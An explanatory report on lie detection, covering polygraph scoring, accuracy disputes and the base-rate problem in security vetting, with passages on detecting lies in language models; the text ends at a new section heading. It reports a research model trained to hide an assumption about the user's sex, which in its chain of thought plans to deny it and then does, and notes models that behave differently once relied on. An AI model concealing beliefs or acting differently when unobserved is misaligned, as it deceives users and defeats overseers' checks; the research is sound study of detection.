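# Lie detection in human vetting and the prospect of reading AI motives directly

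## What are lie detectors supposed to tell us about trustworthiness?

Lie detection is the attempt to determine by measurement whether people believe what they are saying. The best-known instrument is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Researchers have also tried brain scanners, and in the 2020s they began to build detectors for AI language models. Police forces use lie detectors to investigate crimes. Security agencies and some employers use them more ambitiously, to decide whom they can trust with money, weapons or secrets.

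An agency that vets a recruit wants to know how he will act in ten years, when he is alone with classified files. Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether he believes what he has just said, which is at best a clue to how he will act.

### Conduct and character

Conduct is what a person observably does. Character is the set of lasting motives and dispositions that produce conduct, and a motive is the goal or concern that actually moves someone to act. Quite different motives can produce the same conduct, which makes it hard to decide whom to trust.

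Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the standard example of honest conduct that doesn't establish an honest motive. A merchant with a busy shop charges everyone the same price, including children. Kant argued that this honest service doesn't give customers sufficient reason to think the merchant acts on principles of honesty, because charging the same prices was also to his advantage. In a commentary on Kant, the philosopher David Velleman compares two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants more customers. The other would rather shortchange people and refrains only because it would be wrong. Since both give correct change, a customer can't tell them apart by counting it.

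Kant thought that good conduct from the wrong motive was "only contingent and precarious", since the same motive will at other times lead to bad conduct. This matters to an employer, even though Kant's own question was which actions have moral worth. Some decades earlier, David Hume had similarly argued in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?* that if people were honest only out of concern for their interest or reputation, their honesty would end wherever that concern ended. The merchant charges fair prices to protect his trade, so he has no such reason to be fair to a stranger who will never come back and never talk to the neighbours.

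Applicants to a security agency know that the agency is looking at them, and employees know about the audits. The agency therefore gets plenty of evidence about how people behave when they know they are being watched, but much less about how they behave when they think they aren't, which is when a spy or a thief does the damage.

Philosophers disagree about whether the motive matters for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes "risk-assessment" views, on which people are trustworthy if they are willing, for whatever reason, to do what others rely on them to do. On this view, Kant's merchant is trustworthy for as long as his incentive lasts. Other philosophers require a particular motive, such as goodwill or moral integrity. They give the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them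 around for his sexual daydreams. Even if his conduct never changed, the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew the reason for it. An agency can probably leave this dispute open because its concern is future conduct. Even on a risk-assessment view, it must estimate whether the motive will last, which is hard to do without knowing what the motive is.

The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the common criteria for US security clearances, state that even constant monitoring would not make motives irrelevant: "No amount of oversight or security procedures can replace the self-discipline and integrity" of a person with access to secrets. DCSA, the US Defense Department agency that handles background investigations, likewise describes clearance as a finding that someone is "able and willing" to safeguard classified information. An agency can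 test ability but has to infer willingness.

Officials infer trustworthiness from a person's life history. Under the Security Executive Agent's guidelines, unpaid debts count against an applicant because they may show poor self-control or unwillingness to follow rules. The same debt counts less if it came from a medical emergency or a lost job and the applicant dealt with it responsibly. Officials therefore already consider the reasons behind a person's conduct, and the guidelines list "motivation" among the factors they should weigh. The guidelines acknowledge that there is no positive test for loyalty, only negative indicators such as support for acts against the United States.

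Hume wrote that when we praise an action, we care about the motive that produced it, but we cannot look within directly, so we treat actions as signs of motives. A lie detector is appealing because it seems to offer a way to look within.

### Language models as examinees

Developers of AI systems face a version of the same problem, since a language model that behaves well during testing may behave differently once people rely on it. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It turns each piece of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them by arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. The intermediate results, which change with every text, are called activations. Many recent models also write out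 some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe a model they trained to assume that its user was a woman and to hide the assumption. When a user asked it to translate a first-person sentence into French, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the user was female, and it used the feminine form "allée" in the translation. When a user asked outright whether it took them for male or female, the model again wrote the user's sex in its chain of thought, along with an instruction to deny knowing it, and then answered with a denial.

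Developers can inspect an AI model in ways that no one can inspect a person. A developer has the weights and runs the model on its own machines, so it can copy every activation exactly. It can ask the model the same question a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and see how the answer changes when it changes one word or overwrites some activations partway through. It can also train a copy to have a known flaw and check whether a detector finds it. Someone examining a person has sensors that measure indirect signs of thought, such as sweat or blood flow, and the person remembers the last session. But a model's activations come without labels, so researchers have to work out which patterns correspond to which properties, often by training a small classifier called a probe. The chain of thought is readable, but it is text the model produces and may omit part of what determined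 the answer.

### Four things an instrument might read

A lie detector might measure arousal, the belief that a statement is false, knowledge of a fact, or a motive, though people speak as if all lie detectors measured the same thing. Suppose someone has stolen a bag from a locked office and a security officer is questioning the staff.

Arousal is the body's state of alert, with a faster heartbeat and sweating palms. A frightened thief will show it, and so will an honest clerk who is afraid of losing her job. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, an overview of research on physiological testing, the main obstacle to detecting deception directly is that no bodily response is specific to it, and in a real investigation the question "Did you do it?" arouses honest and deceptive suspects alike. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph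 and Lie Detection* (2003), a major scientific review, reached the same conclusion about the physiology. An instrument could therefore measure arousal perfectly and still be a poor guide to who is lying. Language models have no heartbeat or sweat glands, so they have no obvious counterpart to arousal for an instrument to measure.

The belief that one's own statement is false is much closer to what people mean by a lie. Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains. The dictionary definition, a false statement made with intent to deceive, wrongly requires the statement to be false. If the thief believes the bag is in his car and tells the officer it is not, he is lying, even if a friend has moved it and his words happen to be true. An earlier version of the entry gives the most commonly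 accepted definition as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, made with the intention of deceiving the audience about its content. In this report, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Many definitions also require intent to deceive, which affects what a detector has to find. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents a detector for language models that targets only statements the model believes to be false. It expressly leaves out deceptive intent, as well as statements that are true but misleading. Such a detector could work perfectly and still miss a clerk who deceives the officer with carefully chosen truths.

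*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that a model has an internal feature that is active only on true statements or only on false ones, whoever made them. Such a feature would be useful for building a lie detector, but it would also respond when the model merely reads a false sentence that a user has typed, which is not lying. A false answer from the model is not necessarily a lie either. Cooney and colleagues consider a model trained to claim that the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and the training may instead have changed the belief or produced a reflex with no belief behind it.

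An examiner can also test whether someone knows a particular fact, which doesn't require asking anyone to lie. In a concealed information test, the examiner presents one true detail of the crime among several plausible alternatives and looks for a distinctive response to the true one. *Memory Detection 2.0*, a report on an online version of such a test, gives the example of a murder weapon: the examinee sees a knife, a gun, a hammer, a trophy and an axe, and only someone who knows about the crime should recognise the knife as special. Nervousness matters less here, because an anxious innocent person has no reason to be more anxious about the knife than about the axe. But the test can establish only recognition. *Variation of picture angles and its effect on the Concealed Information Test* notes that innocent people will not recognise the key details provided that they neither took part in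 the crime nor read about it. In the office case, a cleaner who saw the bag on the desk that morning would recognise its colour, and so would anyone who had heard the staff gossip.

Motive is the furthest removed from all of these. If the officer asks Kant's merchant whether he charges everyone the same price, he will truthfully say yes. A perfect lie detector would clear him without revealing why his prices are fair. The officer can ask him why, but people can be sincerely wrong about their own motives. The same may be true of AI models. Cooney and colleagues think it likely that developers could train a model that has harmful goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest. Conversely, a clerk may lie from a motive that many employers would forgive, such as shielding a frightened colleague.

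It is also unclear what a motive detector should respond to. A detector of the desire to cheat would flag Velleman's second shopkeeper, who would like to shortchange his customers but never does, and would pass the one who gives correct change because it is good for business. A better detector would have to identify which of a person's concerns decided the action and would also decide the next one.

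### How a test is scored

Evaluators assess a test in much the same way whatever its target. Suppose an examiner asks ten employees whether they have ever stolen from the company, and five of them lie. The instrument gives each employee a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most suspicious. The liars score 10, 9, 7, 6 and 2. The truthful employees score 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The examiner must choose a threshold, the score at which the test flags someone as a liar.

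| Threshold | Liars flagged (sensitivity) | Truthful people flagged (false positive rate) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 7 of 10 |
| 6 or more | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 8 of 10 |
| 2 or more | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 10 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of actual liars the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people it flags. Every row of the table uses the same instrument. Lowering the threshold flags more liars but also more truthful people, so the choice of threshold depends on how harmful it is to miss a liar compared with flagging a truthful person.

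Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold. The accuracy index, called AUROC in the AI literature, is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Here the liar has the higher score in 19 of the 25 possible pairs of a liar and a truthful employee, so the index is 19/25, or 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. An index of 0.76 does not mean that the test is right 76 percent of the time, because the share of correct verdicts varies with the threshold, as the table shows.

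It also varies with the base rate, the share of liars in the group. In the example the base rate is 50 percent, and at a threshold of 6 four of the five people flagged are liars. If the examiner used the same test and threshold on 1,000 employees of whom only 10 lie, a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent would mean flagging 8 liars and 198 truthful people, so only about 4 percent of those flagged would be liars. The test's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second group has far more truthful people who can be wrongly flagged. A low base rate can also make a useless test look accurate, since one that cleared all 1,000 employees would be right 99 percent of the time. Some researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. On that measure the useless test scores 50 percent,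 the same as guessing.

None of these figures shows what the instrument measured. If every liar in a study is nervous and every truthful person is calm, a device that measures only arousal will score very well as a lie detector, but it will fail when used on a truthful person who is nervous. Researchers need separate evidence of construct validity, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure and not something that often accompanies it.

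All of the scores also depend on ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied, which the example assumes. Researchers in a laboratory can tell some volunteers to commit a mock theft and deny it, but in a real investigation they may have to wait for a confession, which may never come. With a language model, they must first show what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* accepts either clear evidence in the text in front of the model, such as the output of a software tool, or a training history in which the model could have done well only by absorbing the fact. For one of their tests, Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt encouraged it to lie. Ground truth about motives is harder to get, because an evaluator would need an independent record of why someone acted. The merchant's ledger would show the same fair prices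 whether he cared about honesty or only about his trade.

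## How does a polygraph test work, and how accurate is it about a known event?

A polygraph measures arousal, and an examiner infers from that whether someone is lying. The method has its best chance of working in a specific-incident test, which concerns one known event such as a theft, because the examiner can ask precise questions, the examinee knows whether he did it, and investigators may be able to find out the truth independently.

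Psychologists and police officers developed the polygraph in the early twentieth century. In 1914 the Italian psychologist Vittorio Benussi published findings on how breathing changes when people lie. A year later William Marston, an American psychologist and lawyer, devised a deception test that used blood pressure, and he later tried to get its results admitted in court. In 1921 John Larson, a police officer in California, combined the breathing and blood pressure measurements in his polygraph. His protégé Leonarde Keeler made the machine portable and added a measure of sweating. Marston and Larson both found that blood pressure rose when people lied, and Marston thought the cause was fear.

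### An examination from start to finish

Suppose the officer investigating the bag stolen from the locked office sends a clerk for a polygraph test. Before attaching any sensors, the examiner interviews her. According to the National Research Council, he goes through the questions with her so that they both understand them the same way, and he may try to convince her that the machine will catch any lie. Often he has her lie about something trivial and then shows her that the instrument detected it. Some of these demonstrations involve deceiving the examinee. The rationale is that if examinees trust the machine, a thief will fear questions about the theft more than an honest person will. Studies offer some evidence that such demonstrations improve accuracy, but the results are mixed.

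The examiner then attaches the sensors. Bands around the chest and abdomen record breathing, and a cuff on the arm records heart rate and changes in blood pressure. Electrodes on the fingers record the skin's electrical conductivity, which increases as the sweat glands become active. The clerk answers a series of yes-or-no questions, with pauses for her body to settle, and the examiner usually repeats the series at least once. The record is called the chart.

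To score the chart, the examiner compares her responses to "relevant" questions, which are about the theft, with her responses to other questions in the same series. He compares them because some people react more strongly than others to every question. In one common method, he pairs each relevant question with a comparison question and scores each type of response from −3 to +3, with a negative score meaning that the relevant question produced the stronger reaction. He then adds the scores. A total well below zero counts as deceptive, one well above zero as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive. Computer programs can also do the scoring.

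If the chart suggests deception, the examiner goes back to questioning. He might tell the clerk that she seems to be having a problem with one of the questions and ask whether she can think of a reason. If she misunderstood it, he explains it and tests her again. She might instead remember that she once borrowed a colleague's keys, or she might confess. The National Research Council called it misleading to treat the examination as a purely physiological measurement, because the result also depends on the interview. Many people in the field believe that suspects produce different charts for an examiner hired by their own lawyer than for one working for the prosecution. The committee found this plausible and compared it to the way some patients' blood pressure rises in a doctor's surgery.

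### The questions and the theory behind them

The oldest way of arranging the questions is the relevant-irrelevant format. The examiner mixes questions such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" with ones that nobody has a reason to lie about, such as "Is today Monday?" In theory, a robber will react more strongly to the question about the bank, while an innocent person, who is telling the truth, will react to both in the same way. But an innocent suspect also knows which question could send him to prison, so he may react more strongly to it too.

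Examiners developed the comparison question format to deal with this problem. In *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, a 2011 report for the American Polygraph Association, Gougler, Nelson and colleagues trace its modern versions to work John Reid published in 1947. Reid showed that adding questions meant to provoke a reaction from truthful people could reduce false positives. The examiner might ask the clerk, "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Most people have taken a pen or two but would rather not admit it during a theft inquiry. The examiner expects her to lie, or at least to feel uneasy about saying no. In another version, he tells her to answer no to a question like this even though they both know the answer is probably yes.

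In theory, an innocent clerk should worry more about the pens, because she can truthfully deny taking the bag, while a thief should worry more about the bag. But an innocent clerk who is terrified of a false accusation may react most strongly to the question about the bag, and a thief may not find that question especially alarming. The examiner also has some freedom in choosing the comparison questions, so two suspects in the same case may face different tests.

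In the concealed information format described earlier, the examiner looks for recognition instead. In a burglary case, he might ask where the burglar got in and offer the front entrance, the kitchen door, a bathroom window, the balcony and a room on the second floor. The theory relies on the orienting response, the body's automatic reaction to something new or significant. An innocent person has about one chance in five of reacting most strongly to the true answer. If the examiner asks five such questions about different details, and the reactions are independent, the chance of this happening every time is about 1 in 3,125.

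That calculation assumes that innocent people don't know the details and that the burglar noticed and remembers them. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) report in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* that the necessary conditions rarely hold in real investigations, and that field data on this format show many guilty people passing. Only Japan's police use the format widely, and their roughly 5,000 tests a year would cover about 0.6 percent of the criminal acts they investigated in 2018. Elsewhere, examiners mostly use comparison questions.

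The National Research Council considered the theory behind the polygraph weak, particularly for the formats that depend on fear or arousal. A verdict of "deceptive" is justified only if several conditions are met. Lying on a relevant question must produce a mental state that the comparison questions don't produce. That state must cause particular bodily changes, the sensors must detect them, and the scoring must pick out the right features of the chart. The same pattern must also have no other cause, such as anger at being accused.

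Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why lying should cause a reaction. According to conflict theory, a lifelong habit of answering honestly conflicts with the motive to lie, and this conflict produces a larger response than either would alone. One problem with this theory is that people also respond when they listen to the questions without answering. Another is that a wrongly accused person may be in conflict too, for instance with an examiner who keeps returning to the same question. According to conditioned response theory, people learn as they grow up to associate lying with an emotional reaction, which the relevant question then triggers. The committee found that nobody had investigated any of these theories in detail in polygraph testing, and it found no serious effort to establish construct validity.

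As practitioners might reply, a test can work even if nobody understands why, and doctors used aspirin for decades on that basis. But evidence of accuracy covers only the kinds of people and situations that researchers have tested. If a polygraph distinguishes students who took part in a staged theft from students who didn't, that shows only that it works on similar people in similar situations. Researchers can't run systematic trials on spies, so a security agency that wants to extrapolate to them needs a theory that explains when the test will fail.

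### What the National Research Council found

The US Department of Energy began requiring about 1,300 employees in sensitive positions to take polygraph tests in 1999. It then commissioned the review that the National Research Council published in 2003. The department was mainly interested in screening, but there was so little research on screening that the committee had to rely mostly on studies of specific incidents.

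A National Research Council committee collected 194 polygraph studies and found only 57 that met minimal scientific standards and contained usable figures. The standards included having independent evidence of who was lying and having the tests scored by people who didn't know. The committee described all 57 as focused on specific incidents, since the few that imitated screening mostly used staged offences. It judged that relatively few of the 57 were good enough to have won funding from the main US science agencies.

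Most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments with mock crimes. The National Research Council extracted 52 laboratory datasets covering 3,099 examinations, mainly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The median accuracy index, which is not a percentage of correct verdicts, was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets fell between 0.81 and 0.91.

The committee also found seven usable datasets from real investigations, covering 582 tests. Their median index was 0.89, which is statistically indistinguishable from the laboratory result, but individual datasets ranged from 0.711 to 0.999. In the laboratory, concealed information tests had a slightly higher median (0.88) than comparison question tests (0.85), but the difference could easily be due to chance because only 13 of the datasets used concealed information tests.

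Results varied widely around the medians. At thresholds where about 10 percent of truthful people failed, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent. If 100 thieves and 100 innocent people took each test, the test in the worst study would catch 43 thieves and the test in the best would catch all 100, while each would falsely accuse about 10 innocent people. At thresholds where 30 percent of truthful people failed, sensitivity still ranged from 64 to 100 percent. Small samples account for some of this variation, since the median laboratory dataset had 48 people, but the committee thought the differences were too large to be sampling error alone. It found little else to explain them. Study quality and funding source made no clear difference, and newer studies did not report higher accuracy than older ones.

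### Why the committee thought the figures were too high

The committee nevertheless thought that these figures probably overstate accuracy in real investigations, partly because laboratory conditions are unusually favourable. The volunteers know exactly what they did and take the test soon afterwards, and the examiners and equipment are better than average. The National Research Council compared this with medicine, where diagnostic tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first trials. Early trials tend to use patients who clearly have or don't have a disease, but doctors later use the test on people with mild cases or several illnesses.

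Polygraph examiners have often argued that real criminals may be easier to detect than volunteers in a mock theft, because criminals have more to fear from failing the test and volunteers lose very little. But innocent suspects also have more to fear, and their fear could make them look guilty. The committee found no convincing theory or data to settle which effect is larger. Only one of the laboratory experiments had consequences that mattered to the examinees outside the room, and it was too small to be useful.

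Studies of real cases avoid the artificial stakes, but researchers have trouble establishing who was lying. They usually rely on confessions, and the polygraph itself affects who confesses. An extreme example shows how badly this can distort the results. Suppose polygraph verdicts are no better than coin flips. Detectives have 80 crimes, each with two suspects, one of whom is guilty. For each crime, they test the suspects one at a time in random order, stop when someone fails, and interrogate that person. Half of the guilty people they interrogate confess, and no innocent person does.

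On average, the detectives will carry out 120 tests, and 60 of the verdicts will be wrong. They will interrogate 30 guilty people and get 15 confessions. In five of those 15 cases, they will already have tested and passed the innocent suspect, so the confession confirms that verdict too. A researcher who collects the charts confirmed by confession will therefore have 20, all with correct verdicts. When a guilty person passes or an innocent person fails, nobody confesses, so the study never includes the error. Blind rescoring does not solve the problem, because a second scorer reading the same charts will tend to reach the same verdicts.

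Nobody knows how close real field studies come to this. Detectives have other evidence, and some suspects confess without failing a test. The National Research Council concluded that the procedure probably inflates accuracy, but said the evidence doesn't allow an estimate of how much. Examiners' expectations may also inflate it, because an examiner usually knows something about the case and may run the interview differently with someone he thinks is guilty. There is very little evidence on this. In one study, expectations changed how examiners scored ambiguous charts but not clear ones, and a study of 28 examinations found no effect.

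A National Research Council committee concluded that polygraph tests can distinguish lying from truth-telling at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". This conclusion applies only to tests about a specific incident, given to people who are similar to the research subjects and haven't been trained to beat the test. The committee thought screening was almost certainly less accurate. It also wasn't confident that polygraph accuracy is stable across personalities, medical conditions, social groups or examiners.

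There was little research, for example, on whether race affects polygraph results. In 1,141 examinations from training classes at the US Defense Department's polygraph school, innocent Black examinees failed significantly more often than innocent white ones, but no research report on those data was available. A later study of 375 tests at the same school found no reliable difference. The committee also found essentially no evidence on whether a polygraph result improves the judgments investigators can already make from other evidence.

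### The profession's reply

The American Polygraph Association, the main professional body for examiners, produced its own accuracy estimate in 2011. It had adopted a rule requiring members to use validated techniques starting in 2012, and a committee of members reviewed the literature to see which techniques qualified. The review, by Gougler and colleagues, included 38 studies with 3,723 examinations. It reported an average accuracy of 89 percent for tests about a single event, with 11 percent of results inconclusive. Across all the techniques, including ones that cover several issues at once, accuracy was 86.9 percent and 12.8 percent of results were inconclusive.

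These percentages are balanced accuracy figures that leave out inconclusive results, so they are not comparable with the accuracy index. An investigator who gave single-event tests to 100 suspects, half of them lying, would get about 79 right verdicts, 10 wrong ones and 11 inconclusive results, so the right verdicts would cover about 79 percent of the suspects rather than 89 percent.

The association's committee was more cautious than many earlier advocates. One reviewer of the older literature, Stan Abrams, had put accuracy at 98 percent in 1973, then 91 percent in 1977 and 88 percent in 1989. Gougler and colleagues said the data did not support claims of near-perfect accuracy. They excluded two techniques from their averages even though studies credited both with 99.4 percent accuracy, because the techniques' developers had run and taken part in those studies. For one of the techniques,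 the committee initially received data only on cases that the scorers had decided correctly. The committee also acknowledged that its averages might be too high because of reliance on confessions, unpublished negative results and a lack of independence in some of the other studies.

William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, two longstanding critics of the polygraph, reviewed the research published since the National Research Council's 2003 report in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). They agree that the test beats chance but argue that its error rate is still unknown. They also argue that the quality of the research has changed little, and that advocates have misrepresented the 2003 report by citing it in support of accuracy of 90 percent or more. They are clearly right about the misrepresentation. The report's median of 0.89 for field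 studies is not a percentage of correct verdicts, and the report's committee thought the figures behind it were inflated.

Honts and colleagues replied two years later with a larger meta-analysis of the comparison question test. They used 138 datasets, 59 of which were too recent for the 2003 review, and included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard. They measured accuracy by the correlation between verdicts and the truth, in which an inconclusive result counts against accuracy less than an error does. The average correlation was 0.69, which they convert to an accuracy index of about 0.91. In 11 studies near the middle of their range, examiners were right in 86 percent of the cases where they reached a verdict. People who judge lies without an instrument are right about 54 percent of the time. *Lie Detection*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*,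 likewise found that physiological methods do better than judging from a person's demeanour, but that detection rates remain well below the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether these results carry over to real investigations. According to their opponents, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar largely dismiss laboratory studies as a guide to real investigations and use a thought experiment to show how a test that performs at chance could appear highly accurate. Honts and colleagues answer that accuracy rises with motivation, which would mean that laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy. The average correlation was 0.61 in experiments with no incentive, 0.65 in those with some reward or penalty, and 0.76 in field studies.

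This argument is weaker than it looks. When Honts and colleagues analysed only the experiments, motivation made no statistically significant difference. The effect depends on the field studies, where examinees had more at stake but researchers mostly relied on confessions. Higher motivation and biased selection would both produce higher figures, and the comparison can't show which one did.

Honts and colleagues have better evidence from two field studies that used paired testing, in which the examiner tests two people who contradict each other, so one of them must be lying. The researchers could estimate accuracy without a confession. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, against an average of 0.71 for field studies generally. If reliance on confessions were badly inflating the usual results, the correlations in these two studies should have been lower. But there are only two such studies,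 and the critics dispute the method.

Many people in the debate over polygraph accuracy have a stake in its outcome. Charles Honts has researched comparison questions since 1980. His co-author Mark Handler worked for the lie-detection company Converus and sat on the association's 2011 committee. Experts on both sides testify in court. This doesn't show that either side is wrong, but it makes independent field experiments more valuable, and in 2003 a National Research Council committee could not find one. The committee described how such an experiment might work. An agency would randomly assign people to a real polygraph test or to one in which the examiner unknowingly reads somebody else's chart. It would file the results without acting on them and later establish the truth by the same method for everyone. The committee recognised that agencies convinced of the polygraph's value might think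 it unethical to withhold the results.

Even if the advocates' figures are right, a particular examiner may do much worse than the published average. Honts and colleagues point out that only 26 US states license examiners and that many practising examiners did not attend an accredited school. They also describe an FBI agent's testimony in a 2016 criminal case that the bureau puts great weight on not missing guilty people and treats inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts had estimated from government data that under this policy 83 percent of innocent examinees would be interrogated. The bureau may accept that rate because it uses the test partly to obtain confessions, but a failed test under such a policy is very weak evidence of guilt.

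### Countermeasures

Nearly all of these figures describe examinees who were not trying to beat the test. Countermeasures, meaning anything an examinee does to defeat the test, can reduce its accuracy. Honts and colleagues, who defend the polygraph, accept that experiments have shown it to be vulnerable to them. But they say the evidence on how often people use countermeasures in practice, and how well they work, is only anecdotal. The association's 2011 survey left out results from examinees whom researchers had told to use countermeasures.

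The National Research Council was most concerned about serious security threats, such as spies, who have strong reasons to prepare for the test and may have a foreign government's help. It could not establish whether examiners can reliably detect countermeasures when they look for them. Its committee asked the relevant federal agencies for any classified research on the subject and for a classified briefing, but their responses revealed no such research.

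## Why does the polygraph do badly at vetting, and why do agencies still use it?

When police test a theft suspect, they already know that a theft took place. A security agency that tests its whole staff usually has no particular offence in mind, and almost everyone it tests is loyal. That makes screening much harder than investigating a known event, even with the same machine and examiner.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

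The National Research Council illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are spies. Everyone takes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than its committee expected from real polygraph screening. The agency can choose a strict threshold that most spies fail or a lenient one that few loyal employees fail.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
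|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the strict threshold, 1,606 people fail, and the agency must find the 8 spies among them. Only 41 people fail at the lenient threshold, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without a test would be correct for 99.9 percent.

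Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows where the last row of the table comes from. The share of failing employees who are spies is the number of spies who fail divided by the number of people who fail. The first number depends on the base rate (here 0.001) and the sensitivity (0.8 at the strict threshold). The second also includes loyal employees who fail, and so depends on the false positive rate, which is 1,598 out of 9,990, or about 0.16. Therefore:

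P(spy, given a fail) = (0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16) ≈ 0.005

This tiny result is easier to understand using odds. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (80 percent against 16), so a fail multiplies the odds by five, giving 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200.

Now suppose the police give the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, and a fail raises them to 5 to 1, so 83 percent of the suspects who fail are guilty. At the lenient threshold, where a guilty person is about 51 times as likely to fail as an innocent one, the figure is 98 percent. A detective could reasonably treat a fail as strong evidence against a suspect, but an employee who produced an identical chart in security vetting would still very likely be loyal.

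A somewhat better test would not solve the problem. For even half of the people who fail at the strict threshold to be spies, no more than 8 loyal employees could fail. The false positive rate would have to drop from 16 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

The committee calculated these figures from a simple statistical model and warned readers not to take them literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold. Real screening probably does worse. In the same model, a test with an index of 0.80 would fail about 3,600 loyal employees at the strict threshold and about 210 at the lenient one, without catching any more spies.

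Nobody knows the true base rate either. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and thought serious threats would still be very rare if there were ten times as many as publicly reported. Unauthorised disclosures, including what the committee called "pillow talk", are probably far more common, so a failed test is better evidence of an indiscretion than of espionage.

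Cancer screening has a similar problem, since most people who test positive don't have cancer, but doctors can then order a biopsy, which is more accurate. Security agencies have no comparable second test. They can only open detailed investigations, and the strict threshold would require 1,606 of them. A commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers concerned were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, with "a devastating effect on morale".

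Agencies have mostly avoided this by being lenient. Of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations that the US Defense Department reported on in 2001, only 290, about 3 percent, produced significant reactions or substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for years, the bureau tested about 700 of its staff and said that fewer than 1 percent still had unresolved results. The strict threshold in the example would have failed about 16 percent. The committee inferred that most serious spies who took these tests would pass.

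### Vague questions and future conduct

An examiner investigating a theft can ask whether the clerk took the bag, but one screening staff has to ask something broader, like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" Suppose an engineer once told his wife why he would be working late that month. He may not know whether this counts. If he answers no but worries that it does, he may react like a liar even if his answer is correct by the agency's rules. A careless colleague who has revealed much more, but never thought about it, may answer no calmly.

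The National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for what should count as a truthful answer to such questions. Without those criteria, accuracy is also hard to measure. If the engineer fails and then admits to the remark, an evaluator could count the result as a success, because he was hiding something, or as a false alarm, because he isn't a spy.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), the American Polygraph Association argues that there is no reason to expect screening tests to be much less accurate than tests about a known event, because both record the same bodily responses and may rest on the same psychological principles. But using the same sensors doesn't help an examinee who is unsure whether his answer is a lie. The association acknowledges that there is hardly any direct evidence either way,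 and blames a lack of research funding. The National Research Council's committee found only one field study of real screening, which was flawed and had results consistent with lower accuracy.

Since no particular offence limits the questions, someone also has to decide how much of a person's life the test should cover. Ukraine's security service and its anti-corruption bureau disagreed about this in 2026. UNN's *Have you received assignments from the intelligence services of foreign countries?* quotes a general in the security service, who described an examination of five or six hours that covers suicide attempts, illnesses, drug use, corruption and contacts in Russia. He accused the bureau of fearing a question about foreign assignments. The bureau replied that the proposed list of questions went beyond what the law allows.

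Testing job applicants is also difficult because a recruit whom a foreign intelligence service will approach in eight years has no espionage to hide today. The examiner therefore asks about past misconduct, such as drug use, hoping it indicates future unreliability. The examiner must then infer from the chart that the applicant lied about drugs, and from that lie that the applicant might later betray the agency.

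The National Research Council questioned the second step, asking whether past drug use, or lying about it on a polygraph test, predicts future spying. To find out, an agency would have to follow its recruits for years, including some who had failed the test. The committee found no study that measured whether adding a polygraph to background checks and other sources improves the prediction of crime or any other relevant behaviour.

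Even a strong link between lying about drugs and spying would not help much, because espionage is so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 applicants who don't lie about drugs become spies, and that those who do lie are ten times as likely to. Then 99 percent of the applicants who lie about drugs would never spy.

Agencies nevertheless turn people away on this kind of evidence. Brian O'Neill worked at the CIA for 27 years and oversaw personnel vetting. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), he describes agencies that halted clearances because an examiner noticed raised reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, although nobody ever documented any disqualifying behaviour.

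### From the weapons laboratories to the leak inquiries

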